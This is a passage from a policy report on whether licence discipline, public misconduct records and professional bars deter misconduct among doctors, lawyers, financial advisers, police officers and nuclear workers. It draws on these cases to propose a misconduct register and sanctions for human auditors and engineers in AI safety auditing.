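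## Does licence discipline deter doctors and lawyers?

The evidence that the threat of losing a licence changes behaviour is weaker for doctors and lawyers than for drivers, although medical boards and bar authorities were revoking licences long before Italy or Quebec introduced penalty points. Road deaths are counted whether or not anyone broke a rule, but a doctor's needless operation or a lawyer's theft from a client usually comes to light only if somebody complains and a board investigates. A fall in disciplinary cases could therefore mean less misconduct or fewer investigators.

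Comparing disciplined professionals with colleagues who have clean records doesn't show whether discipline deters, because the two groups differed before any sanction. The board may also watch someone more closely after a first case, which makes it more likely to catch a second violation.

### How often do boards act?

Allensworth and Gallagher write that only about 2% of complaints against physicians lead to public discipline, but that figure comes from Georgia alone. A 2020 state audit, *Georgia Composite Medical Board*, counted 18 public disciplinary orders among about 1,050 cases that the board closed in a year. Another 17% of cases ended with a private letter of concern, and 81% ended with no action.

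Georgia is unusually lenient with doctors. The audit found that six other states disciplined them at three to nearly six times Georgia's rate, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (2026) still ranked the state next to last for serious discipline. The share of complaints that lead to public action nationally is therefore probably above 2%, although other states' higher discipline rates may partly reflect more complaints per doctor.

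Another indication is how often boards discipline doctors after someone has paid a malpractice claim against them. Allensworth and Gallagher cite a 2007 analysis by the consumer group Public Citizen, in which a doctor with ten payouts had only a 33% chance of board discipline. In Illinois, doctors with five or more payouts had a 31% chance. A payout doesn't prove incompetence, because insurers sometimes settle weak claims and patients sue some specialists more than others.

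A state medical board's inaction is harder to explain away when a hospital has already acted against the doctor. *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* (Levine, Oshel and Wolfe) looked at 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their right to treat patients there between 1990 and 2009. Only 45% also had a state licensing action on record.

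The odds for lawyers look similar. In 2018, disciplinary agencies in 45 states and the District of Columbia received 83,073 complaints, and 2,872 lawyers received public discipline, according to Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*. That is about 3.5 disciplined lawyers for every 100 complaints. Of those lawyers, 631 were disbarred, losing their licence to practise.

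Boards are also slow. In Georgia, 10 of the 18 public cases took more than a year. The board also had no power to sanction a doctor whose licence had lapsed, so a doctor under investigation could let the licence expire and leave the state with a clean record there. Tennessee's board took three years to act against a doctor whose prescribing probably led to five overdose deaths in one year.

Delay weakens the threat because the offender keeps earning in the meantime. The AI auditor who would lose $2.3 million from an immediate lifetime bar would lose about $1.5 million if it came three years later.

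Boards mostly wait for complaints, so they miss violations that customers want. Allensworth and Gallagher point out that people who buy illegal prescriptions have no reason to report the doctor. A developer that paid for a lenient safety audit would have no reason to report the auditor either, so an AI regulator would have to inspect audits itself.

### Are boards too lenient?

In most American states, a panel made up mainly of doctors decides whether another doctor keeps their licence. Britain used to do much the same, but changed its system after the case of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered hundreds of patients and stayed on the medical register until a court had sentenced him. Serious cases in Britain now go to an independent tribunal, usually made up of one doctor, one lawyer and one lay member.

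Allensworth and Gallagher coded 482 disciplinary decisions to compare the two systems. They counted a sanction as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily, and included retirement and voluntary surrender of a licence.

| | Tennessee, 2016–2020 | UK, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 264 | 218 |
| Severe sanction, all cases | 56% | 88% |
| Severe sanction, sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
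| Severe sanction, fraud | 63% | 89% |

Tennessee revoked the licence in only a third of its sexual misconduct cases. Its board also found that 79 doctors had prescribed controlled drugs improperly, and let 52 of them continue to practise.

Part of the gap may arise because the figures cover different kinds of cases. British case examiners settle minor violations themselves and send only serious ones to the tribunal, whereas the Tennessee figures include cases that ended in a fine or a reprimand. The gap also appears within the fraud and sexual misconduct categories, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation, although frauds vary in seriousness too.

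Tennessee also took serious action against its doctors at about 2.5 times the UK's rate. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that Tennessee probably has more misconduct, because American doctors can profit from selling prescriptions or needless surgery. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true rate of misconduct in either place.

Other states may not fit the pattern. Heumann, Pinaire and Lerman's *Prescribing Justice* compiled New Jersey disciplinary records that suggested harsh treatment of doctors with felony convictions, although the lawyers interviewed for it described the board as lenient.

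Allensworth and Gallagher blame leniency largely on doctors judging doctors. Law and Hansen (2009), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tested whether the share of board members who were not doctors affected how often a board disciplined doctors. They used data on 65 American boards from four years between 1993 and 2003, and compared each board with itself over time so that lasting differences between states could not distort the result. They found no measurable effect. But no board had a majority of non-doctors, so the data could not show what a British-style panel would do.

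Medical boards that gained independence from the state government took 1.66 more disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, an increase of 23.5% over the average. The increase was clear for restrictions on licences but not for removals. Boards with more members and more staff also disciplined more often. For an AI regulator, hiring enough investigators may therefore matter at least as much as choosing the right panel.

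None of this shows that stricter boards have better-behaved doctors. Law and Hansen counted disciplinary actions, and Allensworth and Gallagher compared sanctions without following the doctors afterwards. A severe sanction does at least stop the doctor from practising while it lasts.

### How many offend again?

A national study by Grant and Alfred (2007), cited by Allensworth and Gallagher, followed doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe sanction. After returning, they were over 20 times more likely to be disciplined than doctors with clean records. For lawyers, the equivalent figure is about 30 times.

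Such ratios sound worse than they are because the starting risk is small. If boards discipline 0.2% of doctors with clean records in a year, a rate 20 times higher means that they discipline 4% of previously sanctioned doctors and the other 96% have no new case that year.

The share of disciplined professionals who offend again varies widely between studies. Rozema (2024), in *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market*, matched employment data on 672,000 American lawyers with public disciplinary records going back to 1990. Of those who kept their licence after a first disciplinary action, 48% offended again and 24% eventually lost their licence. Illinois Courts' *Attorney Discipline* (2019) reports a much lower rate from a review of 25 years of state records. *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) found an even lower rate among doctors and physician assistants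 in Washington state.

| Group | Period | Disciplined again |
|---|---|---|
| US lawyers not disbarred after a first action | Since 1990 | 48% |
| Illinois lawyers on probation | 25 years to 2006 | 26.9% |
| Illinois lawyers censured or suspended | 25 years to 2006 | 18.2% |
| Washington doctors and physician assistants | 2008–2020 | 6.8% |

The differences are partly due to the length of time each study covered. Someone Washington's board disciplined in 2019 had barely a year to reoffend before the study ended, and the board took an average of 565 days to impose a sanction after a new complaint. The Illinois review covered a much longer period, but lawyers disciplined near its end also had little time to reoffend.

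The studies also count different things. In Washington, 48% of the repeat discipline was for failing to comply with an earlier order, which might mean missing a required course rather than harming another patient. Some doctors appeared as repeat offenders because a second state had also disciplined them, which can happen without new misconduct. A study that left out both kinds of case would report a lower rate.

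The length of time covered can't fully explain the gap between Rozema's 48% and the Illinois figures, since both cover decades. States may differ in how closely they watch lawyers after a first offence. If a state disbars its worst offenders immediately, the lawyers who return to practice are a safer group, which lowers the state's repeat-offence rate even if its suspensions deter nobody. People who retire or change careers after a sanction also count as successes, although they have had no opportunity to offend again.

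Researchers in the field admit that the data on recidivism are poor. The medical regulation editorial *Addressing Recidivism* calls them sparse. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* uses one provider's attempt to explain why companies and universities that teach ethics courses to disciplined professionals can't easily find out what happened to them afterwards.

### Is a high repeat rate a reason to bar people for good?

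Suppose a state suspends 100 lawyers and 48 of them offend again after they return. If all 100 would have offended again after a mere warning, suspension stopped more than half of them. If only 48 would have offended again, suspension prevented no repeat offences. The repeat-offence rate is 48% in both cases, so we can't infer from it whether suspension deters.

The case for removal holds whichever of these is true. If the state had disbarred all 100 lawyers, the 48 who reoffended could not have done so as licensed lawyers. A high repeat-offence rate is therefore better evidence for incapacitation than it is against deterrence.

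But removal also ends the careers of people who would not have been disciplined again, and how many depends on which repeat rate is right. At Rozema's rate, disbarring 100 lawyers would stop 48 repeat offenders and remove 52 other people. At the Illinois rate for censured and suspended lawyers, it would stop about 18 and remove 82 others. At Washington's rate for doctors, removing 100 doctors would stop about seven repeat offenders and end the careers of 93 others, and about half of the repeat discipline it prevented would have been for breaking an earlier order.

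A licensing body can reduce this problem by waiting for a second offence before removing someone. Of the 66 Washington clinicians disciplined twice, 11 (17%) were disciplined a third time, whereas 6.8% of all disciplined clinicians were disciplined a second time. The numbers are small, but they fit Allensworth and Gallagher's view that boards should almost never give a third chance. According to California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, Grant and Alfred likewise recommended revocation for doctors who keep incurring penalties and rehabilitation for those who can improve. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* advises boards to consider revocation even for repeated minor violations, especially if attempts to correct the behaviour have failed.

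Sexual misconduct is a harder case, because a second offence would do grave harm. An Atlanta Journal-Constitution investigation, cited by Allensworth and Gallagher, found that about half of some 2,400 American doctors disciplined for sexual misconduct were still practising at the time. In the Washington study, none of the repeat offenders first disciplined for sexual misconduct was disciplined for it again, but there were too few of them to show that it is safe to let such offenders return to practice.

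### Do colleagues take notice?

Very few studies measure whether a licensing board's sanctions deter other professionals. The closest evidence comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Doctors can be excluded from Medicare and other federal health programmes for offences such as fraud and patient abuse. An excluded doctor may keep their licence but loses a large group of paying patients, so exclusion works like debarment.

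Chen, Shin and Jena (2019), in *Physician Deterrence from Fraud and Other Health Crimes*, studied organisations in which the government had excluded a doctor. They used a statistical model to identify colleagues who might also be committing fraud, and tracked those colleagues' bills in a 20% sample of Medicare claims from 2002 to 2014. They compared these colleagues with matched doctors to separate the effect of the exclusion from general billing trends.

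The colleagues' claims and charges fell significantly, though the conference abstract gives no figure for the fall. They saw fewer patients, billed less for each one and charged less per service, which suggests they billed for fewer expensive procedures. The response was greatest in larger organisations and among hospital-based specialties.

Chen, Shin and Jena's *Physician Health Crime Deterrence* (2018), an earlier version of the research, compared doctors who shared patients with an excluded doctor to doctors who shared none. The first group's billing rose in the year before the exclusion and fell back towards the comparison group's level in the year after. The response was larger among doctors who shared more patients with the offender. It was also larger when no court had required the exclusion, so colleagues had less reason to expect it.

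Fear of punishment is a natural explanation, but there are others. A doctor who used to receive patients from the excluded colleague would bill less because the referrals stopped. If the two had been committing fraud together, the scheme may have collapsed without its organiser. The hospital may also have tightened its billing checks. Lost referrals don't easily explain why charges per service fell, and the larger response to unexpected exclusions also suggests doctors were reacting to the news of them.

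Even if fear caused the fall in billing, doctors may have feared something other than exclusion. In the 2019 study, billing began to fall when prosecutors indicted the colleague, before the exclusion took effect. Doctors may have been afraid of prison, or may just have realised that someone was checking, which would fit Nagin's findings on the certainty of being caught.

In a related case, the US Justice Department investigated hospitals that had billed Medicare for unnecessary heart defibrillator implants, and the investigation reduced such implants in Florida by an estimated 22%. Nationally, the estimated savings over ten years were $2.7 billion, nearly ten times the $280 million that hospitals paid in settlements. But the penalty was financial rather than a loss of standing, and some doctors may have stopped because the investigation taught them Medicare's rules.

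Unlike licensing boards, Medicare also has a record of every bill, so researchers can see how doctors who haven't been caught change their behaviour. To measure deterrence in AI auditing, a regulator would need similar data, for example from a second team that repeats a random sample of safety tests and counts how often the original report was wrong.

### Who gets disciplined?

Deterrence also depends on whether people believe that discipline follows from what they did. A 2019 California study found that Black male lawyers were more likely than white male lawyers to be put on probation or lose their licence. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the study adjusted for the number of complaints against each lawyer. Above the Law's *Study Finds That Bar Discipline Is Totally Racist Shocking Absolutely No One* (2019) reports adjusted probation rates of 1.4% for Black men and 0.9% for white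 men, and adjusted rates of disbarment or resignation of 1.6% and 1%.

One possible cause is the kind of practice people work in. Above the Law suggests that minority lawyers more often work alone or in small firms, where they face more complaints about money. Solo lawyers make up 30% of the profession but receive 56% of public discipline, according to ABA Journal's *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers*. A lawyer in a large firm has an accounts department to handle clients' money and colleagues who may notice a missed deadline.

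This explanation doesn't rule out bias. If clients are quicker to complain about a Black lawyer than about a white one who made the same mistake, adjusting for complaints hides part of the discrimination. The remaining gap also doesn't prove that officials are prejudiced, because two lawyers with the same number of complaints may have done very different things. Researchers could test for bias better by giving disciplinary staff matched case files without names or photographs and checking whether the gap persisted.

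The Washington study raises the same question about doctors. Those who had trained abroad made up 29% of repeat offenders, and communication problems led to 75% of the neglect complaints against foreign-trained doctors. The study concludes that language and cultural differences are unlikely to explain everything, and that discrimination may play a part. Doctors who practised alone were 53% of repeat offenders but 7% of the state's practitioners. Isolation may make doctors worse at their work, but some may practise alone because hospitals will no longer employ them.

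An AI regulator could produce a similar pattern between small and large auditors. A small firm might have nobody to check its reports before they go out and no lawyer to answer the regulator's letters. If it expected trouble however carefully it worked, it would have less to gain from being careful. The regulator could inspect a random sample of reports from firms of every size to help find out whether the small firms' work was worse.

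## Do public records of misconduct deter, and should they be permanent?

Most disciplined doctors and lawyers keep their licences, so the record may be the only part of the penalty that follows them to their next job. Some records are open registers that anyone can search, while others are closed databases for employers, licensing boards and a few other users. Regulators also publish lists and press releases, which reach people who weren't looking for them. Because a record does not stop an offender from working, it deters only if readers treat offenders worse and people tempted to break the rules expect that treatment.

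### An open register

BrokerCheck is a free website where anyone can look up a US securities broker. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, uses it to publish their past jobs, qualifications and 23 types of "disclosure", from criminal convictions to personal bankruptcies. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) reports that employers use the site when hiring and regulators use it to decide which firms to inspect. The site had an estimated 263,000 visitors in August 2018.

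In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used BrokerCheck to study US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only six of BrokerCheck's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including settled customer complaints and departures after allegations. About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and roughly a third of those had offended more than once. In a 2017 draft, they calculated that if misconduct were randomly distributed among advisers, only about 2% of those with a record would have offended more than once.

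Employers did react to misconduct, and 48 of every 100 advisers with new misconduct left their firm within a year, compared with 19 of every 100 other advisers. But Egan and colleagues reported in the 2016 version of the paper that 44% of the advisers who left after misconduct found another job in the industry within a year. The figure was 52% for leavers without new misconduct, so the record made only a modest difference to their chances of finding another job. Including those who stayed at their firm, about 73 of every 100 advisers with new misconduct were still working as advisers a year later.

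Those who moved went to firms that paid about 10% less. For someone who had earned $100,000 a year, ten years at 10% less pay would cost about $77,000 in today's money at a 5% discount rate, a real penalty but a small one compared with losing a career.

### Why would a firm hire someone with a record?

Egan and colleagues suggest that many clients don't know BrokerCheck exists or can't interpret what they find there. A firm that serves such clients can hire offenders without losing business, while other firms keep staff with clean records to attract clients who do check. Offenders then gather at the tolerant firms, which weakens the threat of dismissal for everyone who works there.

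Several findings fit this account. The firms that hired more offenders were also less likely to dismiss advisers for new misconduct. Misconduct was about 50% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record. It was also more common at firms that advised ordinary savers. At UBS Financial Services, which serves individual investors, about one adviser in seven had a record, compared with one in 70 at its affiliate UBS Securities, whose clients are more likely to be institutions.

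Egan and colleagues call the evidence about unsophisticated clients suggestive, not conclusive. Trading desk staff have fewer chances to mislead such clients, so some of the gap between firms may reflect the kind of work their employees do. The study also can't show how much misconduct BrokerCheck prevents, because it has no comparison group of advisers without public records.

A public record can't deter brokers who don't know it is public, and some may not know. Honigsberg and Jacob telephoned 554 brokers to ask about removing entries from their records. Only 19 agreed to talk, and some of those were unaware that the public could see allegations against them. That group is too small to represent the industry.

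### Lawyers, prison doctors and police officers

Lawyers show a similar pattern. Rozema found that disciplined lawyers were more likely than similar colleagues to end up in firms with limited oversight and in areas of law with unsophisticated clients. Firms' worries about their reputation seem to explain part of this. But many disciplined lawyers were probably working alone before they were disciplined. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from a book by Rebecca Allensworth, cites research in which only 12% of solo lawyers with a disciplinary record had moved into solo practice after being disciplined.

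The excerpt also reports that one in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons had faced serious discipline in the past, eight times the rate among all doctors in the state. A prisoner can't choose another doctor, so a public register would not protect her even if she read it.

Grunwald and Rappaport, in *The Wandering Officer*, studied 98,000 full-time police officers in Florida over 30 years. In an average year, about 1,100 officers, or 3% of the state's total, had been fired before. Officers fired from their last agency found new police work at half the rate of those who had left voluntarily, and usually at smaller agencies with less money. Grunwald told the Washington Post that these rehired officers lose their jobs about twice as often as others (Linderman 2020).

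The new agencies may have watched rehired officers more closely or dismissed them more readily. Grunwald and Rappaport tested this partly by comparing them with officers hired around the same time by nearby agencies with similar budgets. The rehired officers were still riskier, so the type of agency can't explain the whole difference.

Florida requires an agency to check why an applicant left earlier police jobs, so many of these agencies probably knew about the dismissals. They may have hired the officers anyway because an experienced officer can start quickly and needs no academy tuition, or because the agency seldom pays when an officer harms someone. A Texas drug task force hired Tom Coleman even though its background check had found disciplinary problems. His uncorroborated testimony helped convict most of the about 50 people arrested in the town of Tulia. He was later discredited, and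 the governor pardoned the defendants.

As far as Grunwald and Rappaport could tell, none of the rehired officers had lost their Florida police certification before starting the new job. Certification is effectively a licence, so an agency cannot hire an officer who has lost it, although it can hire one who has been dismissed. A record is therefore a poor substitute for revocation when an offender is too dangerous to rehire.

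### A database that patients cannot search

The US National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), which Congress created in 1986, holds records of malpractice payments, licensing sanctions and hospital discipline. NPDB's *Who can view my report?* says the public has no access. Hospitals, licensing boards and some other health organisations can search it for purposes such as hiring, and hospitals must check their practitioners every two years.

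Closing a database to the public can prevent misreadings. A patient might take a malpractice payment as proof of incompetence when an insurer had cheaply settled a weak claim, whereas a hospital can ask what lay behind the payment. But patients then depend on institutions to use what they know. The Practice reports that only three licensing boards pay an extra $2 per practitioner for automatic alerts. Boards can also look up hospital sanctions, but Levine and colleagues found that boards often take no action of their own.

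Keeping the NPDB closed to the public does not prevent offenders from gathering in a few places either. The Practice describes research in Illinois that found a handful of hospitals with very high shares of disciplined doctors, which suggests that these hospitals ignored the information or even sought such doctors out. A doctor who works alone for cash has no employer to check the database. When Congress considered opening the database to the public, the American Medical Association defeated the plan.

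### Does bad publicity change what other companies do?

The best evidence that publicity deters comes from US workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions, $45,000 in the others). Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, apart from the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this similarity to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces.

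Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about a company's violations, other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. The paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release. Injuries also fell, so it is unlikely that employers had just become better at hiding violations.

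This general deterrence appeared only in areas with strong unions. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear that their own workers could use a press release about a neighbouring employer to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

AI researchers often do have bargaining power, because rival laboratories want to hire them. A frontier developer might therefore fear that its staff would leave or protest after a public finding that it had falsified a safety test. However, the figure of 210 inspections would not apply to AI developers. In a 2017 draft, Johnson notes that OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, so the newspaper may have been how many employers first learned that inspectors were active. The few frontier developers already follow each other closely and would hear of a scandal at a rival without a press release.

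The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept a monthly watch list of facilities under the Clean Air Act for its own use, until the public learned of it in late 2011 and saw the names on some of the lists. Evans (2016) found in *The Clean Air Act Watch List* that the chance of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after a facility first went on the list, and by 15 to 23 points as a result of the public release.

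The list also affected officials, so the larger fall may not be due to facilities' shame. Evans and Stafford (2019), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement*, studied the list as an informal way for the EPA to influence state regulators, who do most of the enforcement. If publication embarrassed a state into inspecting more often, facilities may have been responding to the inspections. The EPA has since dropped the list.

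Both studies concern fresh news about companies. They give a regulator good reason to announce violations promptly, but they don't show whether an announcement should still be online 20 years later, or whether individuals respond the same way.

### What happens when a record disappears?

Since 2007, Florida's bar has posted lawyers' disciplinary records on their online profiles and automatically removed them after ten years. *Hiding Lawyer Misconduct* (Rozema, 2025) found that removing the records had no causal effect on whether lawyers reoffended. ABA Journal's *Expunging attorney discipline records could come with risks, according to new paper* describes an earlier version of the study, which compared these lawyers with others who were disciplined before 1997 and whose records had never been online. The two groups reoffended at similar rates.

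But the lawyers with hidden records were still a risky group. In the five years after their records were hidden, the bar disciplined 1.6% of them each year, compared with 0.2% of lawyers with clean records. Hiding the records therefore deprived clients of a useful warning, even though it didn't make lawyers behave worse.

Financial advisers have a different system, in which a broker can ask an arbitrator to delete, or expunge, a customer's allegation. The rules allow this only if the allegation was false, clearly wrong or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved. Honigsberg and Jacob found 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had made. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

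Brokers who won expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If all the deleted allegations had been false, these brokers should have been no riskier than anyone else. The higher rate alone doesn't prove that deletion made them worse, because brokers who attract complaints differ from those who don't.

To isolate the effect of deletion, Honigsberg and Jacob relied on the fact that FINRA's computer randomly generates the list of possible arbitrators. Some brokers got a lenient list by chance, which made them more likely to win expungement. Among brokers whose cases could have gone either way, those who won later had 0.31 more years with an allegation of misconduct or another expungement than those who lost. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm, so they had more opportunity to offend again.

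Most of the increase consisted of later complaints that were also expunged. Some of those complaints may have been false, and brokers who had won one expungement were more likely to request another. The result is still evidence that deleting records can weaken specific deterrence, but a rise in proven fraud would be more direct evidence.

One likely reason that deletion matters for brokers and not for Florida lawyers is that the Florida bar only takes the entry off its website. It keeps the record, and anyone can still request it. FINRA's expungement also removes the entry from the database that regulators use. Because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, a broker whose offence has been expunged faces a lighter penalty for the next one. Timing may matter too, since the Florida lawyers' records had already been visible for ten years. The two studies can't separate these explanations,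 but they suggest that hiding an old entry from the public is much safer than deleting it from the regulator's records.

### How long is a record useful?

The risk of another offence falls steeply with time but can stay above normal for a decade or more. The table combines figures from the 2017 draft by Egan and colleagues with Rozema's figures from the ABA Journal.

| Group | Chance of new misconduct or discipline in a year |
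|---|---|
| Advisers, one year after misconduct | 11% |
| Advisers, five years after | About 4% |
| Advisers, nine years after | 1.5% |
| All advisers | 0.6% |
| Florida lawyers, in the five years after removal of a ten-year-old record | 1.6% |
| Florida lawyers with clean records | 0.2% |

Part of the fall among advisers may occur because the worst offenders leave the industry, but the reason hardly matters to someone choosing an adviser or a lawyer. A client can usually pick somebody else easily, so even a small extra risk is worth knowing about. That is the best argument for permanent records. Rozema adds that the prospect of lifelong publicity might deter some lawyers from a first offence, though nobody has yet measured whether it does.

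In any year, about 984 of every 1,000 Florida lawyers with hidden records get into no further trouble. On average, records taken offline within the past five years covered only 256 lawyers at a time, so the remaining 1.6% means about four new cases a year. Keeping the records online would warn clients about those four lawyers, but it would also keep the records of about 250 others public. Lasting stigma could also encourage further misconduct by leaving lawyers with little to lose.

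Most reoffending also happens early. Among Florida lawyers who kept their licence after a first offence, 34% offended again within three years, 42% within ten and 45% eventually. A ten-year record would still have been visible when more than nine in ten of these reoffenders committed their next offence.

European privacy law restricts permanent public records about individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Latvian law that let anyone obtain a driver's penalty-point record, because Latvia had not shown that road safety required such wide access. An AI regulator in the EU would likewise have to show why the public needed to see a named engineer's old violations. The GDPR does not protect companies, so an AI company's record could stay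 public for longer.

An error in a public record is harder to justify the longer it stays there. A written complaint can appear on BrokerCheck before anyone has verified it, and Honigsberg and Jacob mention the danger that an entry will name the wrong broker. They conclude that regulators should check allegations before posting them and rely less on deleting them afterwards. The drawback is that clients would not see a true allegation until someone had investigated it.

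The NPDB keeps a report permanently unless the organisation that filed it corrects or withdraws it, or a dispute procedure overturns it. This prevents doctors from erasing accurate reports themselves, but it also means that a doctor with a false report has to persuade the organisation to change it or win a formal dispute.

### Resigning before there is anything to record

An employer that wants to avoid a dispute can let someone resign instead of firing them. The police department in Independence, Ohio, let Tim Loehmann resign after he lost his composure during firearms training. Cleveland's police then hired him without reading his personnel file, and he later shot and killed 12-year-old Tamir Rice. A safety manager at an AI developer who changed the results of an evaluation could also resign quietly and leave with a good reference.

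In medicine, the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) requires a report when a practitioner lets a licence lapse during an investigation or to avoid one. The entry prompts the next employer to ask what happened, although it doesn't prove guilt.

Such rules work only if organisations obey them. A 2016 Illinois law requires police agencies to report findings of serious misconduct when an officer resigns or loses their job. Grunwald and Rappaport cite a 2018 news investigation which found that agencies had submitted only 26 names, and that ten of those officers had found more police work. The national index of officers who have lost their certification is also incomplete. Georgia decertified 562 officers in 2015 and sent none of their names to the index. Grunwald and Rappaport argue that a national database should cover every dismissal for misconduct, and probably every departure of any kind,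 so that agencies could not avoid reporting a dismissal by relabelling it.

### Do records punish everyone equally?

Earlier research found that female financial advisers were about 20% more likely than men to leave their firm after misconduct. Honda (2025), in *Financial Adviser Misconduct and Labor Market Penalties*, reproduced this gap and separated the cases by type of misconduct. One type, departure after allegations, made up nearly half of women's cases but only about a third of men's, and it almost always meant losing the job. The gap disappeared when Honda compared women and men with the same type of misconduct.

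This doesn't rule out bias against women. Employers partly decide whether someone leaves after allegations, so if managers were quicker to push women out, the bias would be in the entries for those departures, which Honda separated from the rest.

The racial gap remained, with non-white advisers about 24% more likely than white advisers to leave their firms. Honda inferred race from names, which produces some errors, and the data lacked details of advisers' performance.

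A permanent register would prolong the effect of any bias in the original decision. *California Initiates Automatic Expungement of Attorney Disciplinary Records* (Flanagan, 2025) reports that California's State Bar has endorsed a plan, partly because of racial disparities in discipline, to remove records other than disbarment after eight years if the lawyer has no new misconduct findings. The plan also required approval from the state's supreme court and legislature. It would shorten the harm from biased decisions without preventing them, and clients would lose accurate warnings about other lawyers. Auditing the original decisions for bias would address the cause.

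### What would an AI register need?

An AI register should state what the person or company did, which rule they broke, how strong the evidence was, what penalty followed and whether an appeal is pending. A label such as "revoked" is not enough, since it could mean fraud or an unpaid fee. The register should also state who ordered the conduct, so that a junior engineer does not take all the blame for an executive's decision. Each person and company would need a permanent identification number, with links between parent companies, subsidiaries and successors. Otherwise an auditing firm could escape its record by closing and reopening under another name.

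A register could show final findings of serious violations to everyone, and minor breaches and unfinished investigations only to the regulator, accrediting bodies and employers filling safety-related posts. The regulator should withhold technical details that could help someone misuse a model, at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

| Entry | Who could see it | When it would lapse |
|---|---|---|
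| An individual's late report or incomplete paperwork | Restricted users | After three years without another violation |
| An individual's unjustified omission of a required safety test | Everyone | After ten years without another serious violation |
| An individual's falsified evaluation | Everyone | No automatic removal, but a right to apply after ten years |
| Resignation during an investigation | Restricted users | When the investigation ends, with a finding in its place if there is one |
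| A company's serious violation | Everyone | Never, but with a note once the company has fixed the problem |

The three- and ten-year periods are based on the Florida figures, which are for lawyers and may not fit AI. North Carolina has a precedent for treating falsified evaluations separately. Lawyers there cannot apply to expunge findings of fraud or false statements to a court, the ABA Journal reports. A lapsed entry would be removed from public view but stay in the regulator's own file, so that a second offence would not count as a first. In the EU, the regulator would have to justify keeping the entry even in its own file.

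Public records carry a risk particular to auditing, because a developer that wants an easy audit could use the register to find an auditor who has been lenient before. A saver who finds a dishonest adviser on BrokerCheck, by contrast, will probably go elsewhere. To counter this risk, the regulator should use the register too, for example by repeating more of the tests done by auditors with a record. It could also publish the share of each auditing firm's staff who have a record, which would expose firms that specialise in hiring offenders.

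The time limit on an individual's entry should start when she is free to return to the work. If it started on the date of the violation, a five-year bar would use up half of a ten-year record before she had a chance to offend again.

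## What happens when people are barred from research or hazardous work?

A formal bar forbids employers from hiring an offender, which a public record alone does not do. A bar can also apply to people who never held a licence, including most AI researchers. US agencies have barred individuals from nuclear work and publicly funded research since the early 1990s, and many of those people had no personal credential to revoke.

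### How does the US bar someone from nuclear work?

Reactor operators in the US hold personal licences, but most other nuclear plant workers do not. Before 1991, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could punish unlicensed workers only through their employer, for example by fining the plant or ordering it to remove someone. The NRC said these actions affected the individual "only indirectly". A removal order applied only to the plant where the violation had happened, so the worker could look for a job at another one.

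A rule adopted in 1991 lets the NRC act against individuals, though not for honest mistakes. The current text, *Deliberate misconduct* (1998) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers plant employees, contractors, suppliers and consultants. They may not deliberately do anything that causes a plant to break the rules, or that would have if no one had caught it. They also may not give the plant or the NRC information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters.

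The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024) reserves bans for the worst cases. Someone whose deliberate misconduct did no harm will often get a notice of violation, or just a letter closing the case if she is junior and little could have gone wrong. A ban generally follows if she had already been warned, if the actual or potential consequences were serious, if she meant to cause harm, or if she tried to draw others in. Its usual length in years depends on her rank and on how much the violation mattered for safety:

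| Position in the organisation | Lower safety significance | Medium | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Junior | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Before deciding, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally lets the person reply in writing, attend a closed meeting or try mediation. If it issues an order, it posts the order under the person's name in *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* for as long as the restriction lasts. It normally removes violation notices after a year.

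Most bans end automatically. The person can then take a job in the industry but usually has to tell the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about the first one. Some orders restore responsibilities in stages. After a radiographer X-rayed his own hand, the NRC banned him for one year and barred him from supervising radiography for three. Other bans have no end date and last until the person can show they are trustworthy.

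### The engineer who signed a false report

One nuclear case resembles an AI auditor or engineer signing a false safety report. In 2001, the NRC asked reactor operators whether nozzles in the lids of their reactors were cracking. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio replied that it had inspected the entire lid in 1996. According to the NRC's order (2006), the engineer who did that inspection approved the reply even though he knew that small access holes and boric acid deposits had let him see only 50–60% of the lid.

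Partly because of the operator's answers, the NRC let the plant run until February 2002 instead of making it shut down by the end of 2001. In March, the operator found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a steel lining about a quarter of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's coolant at that spot.

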